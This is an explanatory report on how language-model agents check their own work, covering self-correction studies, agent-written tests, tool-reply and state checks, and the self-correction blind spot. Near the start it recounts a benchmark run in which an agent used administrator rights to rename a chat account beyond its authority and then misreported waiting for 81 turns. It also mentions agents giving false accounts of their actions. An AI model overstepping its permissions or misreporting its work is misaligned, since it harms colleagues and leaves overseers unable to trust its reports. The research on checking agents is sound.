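# How language-model agents detect their own errors, and how far their checks can be trusted

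## What a self-monitoring agent is and what it should notice

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A self-monitoring agent also checks its work as it goes, then decides whether to continue, repair the work or stop. A check is any step that tests whether the work so far is right, such as the model rereading its answer, a test suite running, or a second model or a person reviewing the work. These agents write software, operate websites and edit spreadsheets, often with nobody watching each step, so the reliability of their results depends heavily on the checks.

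One published run went wrong for want of a check. It comes from a benchmark that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built as a simulated software firm, with its own code host, file store and chat server and with language models playing the staff. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a code repository was. It then had to clone the repository (copy it to its own machine) and start a server. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell what happened. The agent had administrator rights in the chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned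 and the account still under its false name. (Xu and colleagues describe what looks like the same incident a little differently: in their telling the agent could not find the right person and renamed another user.)

Dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the "Alex Turner" run, the fault was the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. That decision caused two errors: a false identity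 in the chat server, and a false belief in the agent's own record that it had asked Alex. The failure was the missing repository and server.

A check during the run works mostly on errors, because the fault is often clear only in hindsight and by the time of the failure it is too late to save the run. But many errors never lead to a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. A check that halted the run at every error would therefore also stop runs that would have succeeded.

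What counts as a departure depends on what the task required, which is more than a finished result. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome wanted, *I* the conditions that must hold throughout, *A* the actions the agent has authority to take, and *B* the budget. Task completion means that *G* holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires every action to lie within *A* and every condition in *I* to hold. A third acceptable ending is safe termination, in which the agent abstains or hands over to someone else. The renaming was therefore already a breach, because *A* did not cover changes to the user directory, and it would have remained one even if the real Alex had answered a minute later and the server had started. The run contained 98 agent actions but changed the outside world only twice, through the renaming and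 the misdirected message. Two observations returned to the agent showed the evidence, but it acted on neither.

### One turn of the loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, builds the text that the model reads (its context), runs the tools, keeps track of state, and schedules checks and retries. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes this division of labour in four early agents.

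1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal, the kinds of action available and the history so far. The model may write some reasoning about what to do next. This is the planning step.
2. The model writes down an action, for instance a shell command or a click. The harness parses that text and executes it.
3. The harness appends the reasoning, the action and its outcome to the prompt. The model "observes" the outcome by reading it on the next call.
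4. Something judges the work so far. The harness may run a fixed test, or it may prompt the same model or another one for a verdict.
5. Depending on the verdict, the run continues with the next step, goes back to repair something, or stops. The model can end a run by returning an answer. The harness can end it too, when the budget runs out or a stopping rule fires.

The trajectory is this accumulated record of reasoning, actions and observations, in order. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write the loop compactly. With *g* for the goal and *τ* for the trajectory up to step *t*, the agent draws its next action from a distribution π(· | *g*, *τ*), and an error detector is a function *D*(*g*, *τ*) that returns 1 for "error" and 0 for "no error detected". The detector therefore works from the same two inputs as the agent. It reads any false statement in the trajectory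 that the agent reads, and it also lacks anything the harness has discarded. The simplest of the METR agents, for example, discarded its earliest actions whenever the context grew too long.

Even a simple check would have been useful in the "Alex Turner" run. After the agent sent the message, the harness could have compared the recipient's account with the one named in the task, using the directory as it was before the agent changed it. A rule in the chat tool could have blocked the renaming. Or, after five turns of waiting, the harness could have prompted the model to look up who had received the question. The timing of a check also matters. In another task from the same benchmark, a simulated colleague told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi on the frontend team next. The agent never contacted her and treated the task as complete. Only a check against the task's requirements when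 the agent stopped would have been certain to come after that mistake.

### Where the loop came from

The alternation of thinking, acting and observing goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which added language to the actions an agent can take. A "thought" does not affect the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and shapes later actions. On questions that required several Wikipedia lookups, grounding its reasoning in the retrieved text kept the agent from inventing facts. In a hand-labelled sample, hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that only reasoned and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct had no separate check, and it had a frequent failure of its own, in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

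Two methods from March 2023 added the missing step. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it, and revises it, repeating the feedback and revision until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed or it reaches a limit (at most four rounds in the experiments). Each revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback. The model receives no outside evidence at any point.

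In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent reviews its errors between attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each attempt, and if the score is bad, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The environment then resets, and the agent tries again with the reflection in its context. Only these reflections carry over as long-term memory, which usually holds just one to three of them. The model's weights don't change.

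People often cite Reflexion as evidence that models can correct themselves, but how the agent learned that an attempt had failed varied by task. For questions over Wikipedia, the environment compared the agent's answer with the answer key, which no deployed agent has. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and ran them. For ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Reflexion tested both a language model's verdict and a hand-written rule. The rule triggered a reflection if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 chores. The 30-action limit would have ended the "Alex Turner" run less than a third of the way through its 98 actions, but it would also cut short much useful work on longer tasks.

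The autonomous agents of the same year needed such a rule. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack on a consenting volunteer. One of the agents ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to finish, without trying any new way of debugging.

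### Noticing, locating, repairing and reporting

To handle an error well, an agent must notice that something is wrong, locate the cause, repair the damage and report what happened. An agent can do any of these badly while doing the others well. Earlier work distinguished fewer steps. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), divides self-correction among a model that produces an output, a critic that examines it and a refiner that repairs it. The critic both notices and locates the error, and none of the three is responsible for reporting it to the user.

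When models used Self-Refine on school mathematics, they could repair more errors than they noticed. The method helped on the other six tasks that Madaan and colleagues tried, but in mathematics the gain was 0.2 percentage points or less for all three models. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of instances. It had about a quarter of the problems wrong, so it must have missed most of its mistakes. When an outside source indicated only that an answer was wrong, the gains rose to 5% or more.

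Agents can also notice an error but fail to locate its cause. The METR agents could hardly miss a command that returned an error message, but they often blamed the wrong thing, for instance concluding that their credentials were invalid when the code had a bug or a software package was missing. Even a successful repair can rest on a wrong diagnosis. In an example from Shinn and colleagues, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stands, walks to desk 2, wrongly concludes that it has found the lamp there, and fails. In its reflection, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first, but it also notes that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, again takes the mug first, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

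The same authors took Reflexion apart on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, which gives some idea of what each part contributes:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, one attempt | 60% |
| Self-written tests, no written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

The agent did not improve with tests alone, although it learned that its programs were failing. With only reflection, it could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and made its results worse. An eight-point difference on 50 problems is only four programs, too few to settle the size of either effect, but the pattern fits the mathematics result.

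Agents can also repair an error without any sign that they noticed it. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories from web and desktop tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, and in 172 of those cases the annotators could find no point at which the agent had recognised the error. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has all the information it needs, then picks the right product. An agent may register a problem without writing it down, so 172 is an upper bound on unnoticed repairs. Noticing without full repair is also common. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, something flagged a problem but no response fully removed the wrong state.

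Reporting comes last and depends on the earlier steps. The agent in the "Alex Turner" run reported diligently for 81 turns, but its reports were worthless because they rested on an error it had never noticed. If it had noticed at turn 40, restored the account name and asked the right person, the task might have succeeded. But a final answer that said only that the server was running would still have left a colleague with a puzzling message and an administrator with an unexplained change in the user directory.

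### A check in numbers

This report uses one numerical example from here on. An agent produces 1,000 candidate solutions, of which 300 are right and 700 are wrong. A candidate solution is the first complete answer or artefact in a run, before the agent has checked it. A check then passes or flags each candidate. It passes 90% of the right ones and flags 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Check passes it | Check flags it | Total |
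|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is right | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Candidate is wrong | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

This table gives four measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong candidates that the check flags, here 420 of 700, or 60%. The other 280 wrong candidates are misses. A false alarm is a right candidate that the check flags as wrong, and there are 30 here, or 10% of the right candidates. Pass reliability is the share of passed candidates that are right, here 270 of 550, or 49%.

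During a run, the agent sees only the columns. It can count 550 passes and 450 flags, but sorting the candidates into rows requires an external evaluator, a test that the agent cannot access and that determines whether the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) keeps the same records for agents that work at a command line: whether the candidate was correct, the result of the agent's own verification and whether the final solution was correct.

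A check that is right about most candidates of either kind has thus produced a pile of approved work that is more often wrong than right. The cause is the large number of wrong candidates going in. If *p* is the share of candidates that are right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

pass reliability = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

With *p* = 0.3, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, this gives 0.27 / 0.55, the same 49%. For a stronger agent that gets 80% of its candidates right, the same check has a pass reliability of 90%. The weaker agent's pass reliability is reduced more by misses than by false alarms. Eliminating every false alarm would raise it only to 52%, while halving the misses would raise it to 66%.

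Reflexion's programming results show how often an agent's own tests misjudge its code. On two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, GPT-4 alone solved about 80%. Among programs that passed the agent's own tests, 98.6% were correct on HumanEval but only 83.7% on MBPP. Reflexion raised the final score on HumanEval from 80% to 91% and lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong programs that passed weak tests. Their figures suggest that sending correct programs back for repair also contributed. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were actually correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

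## Choosing the evidence a check rests on

The number of errors a check catches depends first on the evidence it uses. An agent can re-read its answer, run a test it wrote, read the messages its tools return, or look directly at the database, file or running program it had to change. Each kind of evidence reveals only some errors.

A small support task illustrates the differences. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses it to introduce ThinkingBox, a test environment for business agents. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room. When the agent asks for details, the guest gives a booking reference and says they would prefer to be away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. At the end, the list should contain the preference and the ticket should be marked "solved". The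 agent should also tell the guest that the preference is subject to availability. The table lists five ways the task could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Re-reading the run | A test the agent wrote | The tool's reply | A look at the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends the booking update | Reveals it: the trajectory contains no such call | Reveals it if the test reads the booking | No reply exists | Reveals it: the list is empty |
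| The update returns an error and the agent carries on | Reveals it if the model takes in the error | Reveals it if the test reads the booking | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The agent updates another guest's booking | Reveals it if the model compares the references | Hides it if the test uses the same wrong reference | Hides it: the update succeeded | Reveals it if the checker starts from the guest's reference |
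| The agent takes "quiet" to mean a high floor | Reveals it if the model reads the request differently this time | Hides it: the test looks for "high floor" | Hides it | Shows "high floor", which a checker with the same misreading accepts |
| The agent does not mention availability | Reveals it if the model knows the requirement | Hides it: the booking looks the same | Hides it | Hides it |

Every check compares an observation of what happened with a standard for what should have happened. Looking at the records improves the observation, but the standard still comes from somebody's reading of the request, so the high-floor mistake can get past all four checks. The evidence of the missing remark about availability is only in the conversation, so re-reading is the best of the four checks for that mistake.

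### Re-reading the answer

Feedback is intrinsic when it comes only from the model itself, and external when it comes from anything else, such as a tool, a database or a person. Intrinsic feedback has a limit that follows from how the model produces it. Let *W* be the actual contents of the booking, *τ* the trajectory and *V* the model's verdict when it re-reads. The model computes *V* from *τ* alone, apart from chance in the sampling. Once the trajectory is known, the verdict therefore adds no information about the booking:

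I(*V*; *W* | *τ*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a tool reported success but the change never reached the database, no amount of re-reading will reveal it.

Re-reading can still help when the trajectory contains evidence that the model overlooked. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example from school mathematics in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 applied the 0.75 twice and arrived at 9 bags, or $18. When the researchers told it to find problems with its answer, it corrected the cost to $24. But given the same instruction, it also wrongly reported a mistake in a correct calculation about yogurt.

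To see which happened more often, the researchers had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the models. The GPT-4 figures come from random samples of 200 questions.

| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with correct labels | After two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
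| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains reported in earlier studies also came from using correct labels to decide when the loop stopped, as Reflexion did with its answer key. The loop therefore kept right answers and retried only wrong ones. In the running example of 1,000 candidates, such a label would flag all 700 wrong ones and none of the 300 right ones.

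Without labels, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its mathematics answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant, so the request for a review could push the model towards them. Huang and colleagues suggest that, in general, a good first prompt already gets the model's best response, and a request for review can pull the model away from it by changing the prompt without adding information about the question.

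"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" shows that some apparent gains from revision came from a weak first prompt. One task in the Self-Refine study required a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made this clear. With the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. With the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. Extra calls to the model were also more useful for voting than for revision. On school mathematics, a majority vote over three separate answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. An answer, a review and a revision, which also took three calls, lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version from 75.9% to 75.1%.

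### When feedback helps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field using the rule that, for a fair comparison, any information used in correction must, as far as possible, also be available for the first answer. A method that searches the web only when correcting breaks this rule because it could have searched before drafting, but a method can run code during correction because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

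Under that rule, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks just by being prompted for feedback on them. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than solving. A list of politicians born in New York, for instance, splits into names that the model can check one at a time. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable external feedback or had been fine-tuned, often on more than 100,000 examples of feedback. The main obstacle was producing reliable feedback, since models could usually repair an answer once they had it.

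Two methods from 2023 use tools to check a model's output. Self-Debugging runs the program the model has written and adds the results to the prompt for the next version. CRITIC lets the model check its answer with a tool, such as a Python interpreter for arithmetic or a search engine for facts. Both methods improved the models' answers, but Kamoi and colleagues list CRITIC without its tools among the negative results. Huang and colleagues call code execution a perfect verifier when the problem comes with unit tests that specify the intended behaviour. An agent that has to write those tests itself has weaker evidence that its code is correct.

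The survey covers work up to May 2024. Since then, agents that run code and call tools have become common, so the quality of external feedback now matters more than whether it exists. Models have also become much stronger, so the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model reviews a mathematics answer. Models are still limited by the information they have, though, because even a very capable one cannot determine the contents of a booking it never read.

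Newer evidence for a check that works without outside facts comes from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), which evaluates Leni, a commercial business-analysis agent made by the author's own company. On 100 professional-sounding questions with made-up premises, Claude Opus 4.6 alone rejected the premise in 87% of cases, while Leni, using the same model, rejected it in 97%. Leni's check splits each question into separate claims, and a small model trained for the purpose accepts or rejects each one. In a control, Leni refused none of 100 legitimate expert questions. The result fits the survey's conditions, because the task splits into parts and the checker is fine-tuned, but it does not show that a general model gains from simply checking again.

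### Tests that the agent writes

Running a test gives the agent a new observation. It can reveal a crash, a wrong output or a feature that the latest change has broken, none of which the agent could be sure of from reading the code. But the agent also chooses the test's inputs and expected outputs. If it bases both the code and the test on the same misreading of the task, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

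*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests contribute in practice, using 5,000 runs by six models on 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counts an issue as solved when the agent's change passes a fixed set of tests. The harness let each model decide whether to write its own tests as well. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created test files on only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files on 97.6%.

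Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it started doing so on 93.2% of the issues and produced about 20% more output. It solved 359 issues under each prompt, because it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 13 fewer issues and read 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and read 33% fewer. None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have helped somewhat. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests and short commands of their own, so the experiment measures only what extra test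 files add, not the full value of running code.

The contents of the files may explain part of this. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value automatically, and printing statements outnumbered checks for all five models with enough files to compare. A printed value gives the agent a new observation, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right. Most of the automatic checks passed only if the result matched one exact value, which the agent had to get right itself.

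Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how good such tests are in *SWE-Mutation*. They took 800 software issues with known solutions and created 2,636 "mutants", deliberately broken versions of those solutions. Each mutant fails at least one of the official tests for its issue, and the researchers favoured mutants that had passed several test suites written by a model. They then asked seven models to write tests from scratch for the 500 issues in Python. A suite counted as reproducing an issue if it failed on the original faulty code and passed on the correct solution.

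| Model, with a simple command-line harness | Suites that ran | Suites that reproduced the issue | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 29.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 59.8% | 8.0% | 25.6% |

Most suites ran, but few distinguished the faulty program from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced more of the issues, 40.4%, when it ran in a better harness, Claude Code. Across the seven models, the suites caught 71% of mutants made by simple rules but only 40% of the more realistic ones, so a team that evaluates its tests on crude errors will overestimate them. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably write better tests. Sun and colleagues examined failures across languages and found that the two most common causes were misunderstanding the issue and mismatched software versions. A model that misunderstands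 the issue when writing a test may well misunderstand it when writing the repair.

Models seem to write correct tests more often when they work from the requirements. In *REAgent* (2026), 13% of the tests that models wrote directly were correct, compared with 23% to 46% with a method built around the requirements. Even imperfect tests improved the repairs overall.

Tests from an independent source avoid the shared misreading, but they also have gaps. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added 1,014 tests to 211 benchmark issues, and the solved rates of the ten best repair agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a larger problem, finding that one in five accepted repairs on SWE-bench was wrong. Of the errors it found, 46% were wrong logic and 29% were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed related ones.

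### Tool replies and the resulting state

A tool's reply is external evidence that the agent already receives. It shows whether the tool accepted the call, for instance whether the booking exists and the new value has the right format, but not whether the call was the right one to make.

ThinkingBox is a benchmark of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support desks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on every workflow, starting each run with a fresh copy of the same records. At the end of a run, a program compares the whole database with the expected final state and accepts any sequence of calls that produces that state. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 66.5% of its runs.

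Across 12 of the models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. The researchers then worked out how many of these failures would have looked complete to a simpler check:

| What the simpler check requires | Failed runs it would pass |
|---|---|
| The final message declares the task done and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The agent also made at least one call that changes data | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

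The strictest of these checks would have missed two thirds of the failures. Even if it passed every successful run, only 44% of the runs it passed would be successful.

Earlier tool replies often contained a warning. In about 80% of failures, on average across 14 models, the agent encountered a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel. Under the policy the agent had just looked up, changing the access level required a new request. The 80% figure overstates how often tool trouble caused the failure, because Li and colleagues classified failures using a fixed order of rules that checked for tool trouble first. The figure still supports Microsoft's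 advice that agents should interpret every tool result, change the plan after a failed action and verify the state before reporting success.

In another 10% of failures, a call that changed data succeeded but left the records wrong. Only inspecting the records, or carefully comparing the call with the request, would have revealed the error. A check can also miss errors in parts of the database it doesn't cover. The full comparison found a wrong value in 78% of all failed runs and an unintended extra change in 43%. In the hotel task, a check that looks only for the quiet-room request would miss a duplicate ticket.

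Unlike a deployed agent, the benchmark's evaluator knows the expected final state. A deployed agent can read back the booking, but it must work out from the request and the company's policy what the booking should contain. Records also don't show what the agent tells the customer. For 477 of the 507 workflows, the evaluator checks only the records, so a run with correct records passes even if the agent then gives the customer a false account of what it did. For the other 30, a language model also judges a narrow question about the final message, such as whether it mentions availability.

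### A loop built on independent observation

Leni's spreadsheet check shows what a company can gain from looking at the result during ordinary operation. The loop has four steps:

1. **Execute.** Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. **Observe.** The office program LibreOffice recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. The software library that writes the formulas does not compute them, so without this step the model would never see their results.
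3. **Compare.** A small model trained for the purpose compares the values with the task and flags discrepancies.
4. **Correct.** If there is a flag, Claude Opus 4.6 makes a targeted fix and the small model checks again. The loop runs at most twice.

On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 91.25%, against 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Most of that gain came from better prompts and the rest of the harness, which together reached 89.75%. The loop added 1.5 points, or six tasks. Dastidar reports what the check did on the 397 tasks where it ran:

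| | Check passes it | Check flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Workbook is right | 357 | 0 |
| Workbook is wrong | 32 | 8 |

The check had a detection rate of 20% and raised no false alarms, and the agent repaired six of the eight flagged workbooks. Pass reliability was 92%, only slightly above the 90% of workbooks that were right before the check. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, pass reliability for the weaker agent in the running example would be only 35%.

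The lack of false alarms still has value. In Dastidar's model of a single step, a loop improves reliability only if

(1 − *p*) · *d* · *r* > *p* · *f* · *b*,

where *p*, *d* and *f* are the share of right candidates, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate as before, *r* is the repair rate, and *b* is the share of false alarms in which the "correction" damages good work. With *f* at zero, the loop cannot do harm. The inequality also makes sense of GPT-4's losses in mathematics in 2023. It had 95.5% of the answers right at the start, so for every wrong answer that a review might fix, there were 21 right ones that it might spoil.

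The measured gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The company assessed its own system and took the score for the model alone from a public leaderboard. Dastidar says that differences of less than about three points between runs are unresolved, although the six repairs are recorded individually in the logs. When the company had Claude Opus 4.6 do the comparison on its own workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, so the gain depended on both the evidence and who judged it.

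The main room for improvement is in the 32 missed errors. Catching them could gain up to eight points. LibreOffice had recalculated the formulas in those workbooks too. Dastidar has not yet established whether each error was missed because of the recalculation, the comparison or the reading of the task. Better observation would help only where the recalculation caused the miss.

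## Choosing who does the checking

Leni's spreadsheet loop fixed fewer workbooks when Claude Opus 4.6 checked its own work, so people building agents have to choose the checker as well as the evidence it uses. Four arrangements are common.

| Checker | What it reads | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same conversation | The whole trajectory, including its own earlier turns | Everything |
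| The same model in a fresh context | The task and the work, in a new conversation without the history | The model's knowledge and habits |
| A different model | The task and the work | Whatever the two models learned alike |
| A team of agents | Often one part of the work each | Often the same model |

A checker with a fresh context also lacks some evidence. In the hotel task, the guest's wish to be away from elevators appears only in the conversation, so a fresh checker needs that message in the guest's own words. A summary by the agent can repeat the agent's error. In the "Alex Turner" run, such a summary would have included the false statement that the agent had asked Alex.

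### Errors in the model's own turn

A chat model reads its context as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested how much that label matters by planting the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. One planted error was that 1 + 1 is 3. In the published example, the model corrected the error at some length when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own turn.

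The blind spot is the share of corrections lost when the error moves into the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's message).

On school mathematics, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was the user's and 1.9% when it was its own, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot across 14 open models running without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table gives the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

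| Where the error stood | 286 trivial questions | 1,313 school mathematics problems | 448 problems with real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" adds no information about the question, so the models already had what they needed to correct most of these errors. But correction rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Part of the effect may also come from where the error appears, because a model has to reply to a user's message but can end its turn after giving an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two explanations.

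Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so it can't measure false alarms. In the running example, a harness that appended "Wait" to all 1,000 candidates could also lead the agent to change the 300 right ones.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than the ones a model makes. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. If the 700 wrong candidates in the running example were errors of this kind, moving them to a user's message would expose between 30 and 76. The model may not know enough to recognise the rest, in which case a fresh context cannot help.

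### What causes the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. People who write example answers for a model rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in eight training sets. In the ordinary sets, the median example had none, while in two large sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Few of the examples were about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

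An experiment on two small models supports the view that the turn label affects whether a model corrects errors. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations when text was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's own turn. This gave a direction in the activations that represents whose turn it is. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user's side raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a push of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%. "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

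*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical account instead. Let *h*ₜ be the model's internal state at token *t*, and let the matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describe how a small disturbance passes from one token to the next. The product of these matrices over a whole text, *F*, describes what remains of an early disturbance at the end. The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Repeated application of *F* makes every disturbance die out if ρ is below 1, and makes some grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1, because its own error then persists and makes everything after it agree with the error. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which has a blind spot of 64.2%, and at 0.81 for a small model distilled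 from DeepSeek-R1, which has a blind spot of 9.8%.

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory doesn't explain why "Wait" in particular triggers correction. Under the theory, a marker triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For Llama-3-8B that threshold is −0.13, and κ is never negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous for ρ ≥ 1, but that is where they place the blind spot. To recover Tsui's result they use ρ = 0.95, but their theorem rules out the blind spot at that value. Their proof also treats the model's error as a disturbance of the internal state and the user's error as fixed text, but Tsui planted both as fixed text. The training explanation is better supported, because changing the training data changed the blind spot.

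### How far the result carries over to reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn from text full of corrections. In Tsui's tests their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" appended. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, did show a blind spot of 41.4%. But the headline figure of 64.5% is a poor guide to current agents that reason before they act.

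A reasoning model can also reach the right answer without correcting the mistake in its text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning. On school mathematics, models of the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from 42.7% of the errors on similar problems and 81.9% on harder ones. A silent correction may be good enough for a single answer, but in an agent's trajectory the uncorrected line stays in the record, where a later step or a second checker may rely on it.

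### Rating finished work

Checking usually happens after the work is finished, when the harness prompts a model for a verdict. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own finished work fairly. The models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software issues and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked.

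The researchers used AUROC to measure discrimination, or how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, with the patch in a user's message. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in one of the model's own earlier turns, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

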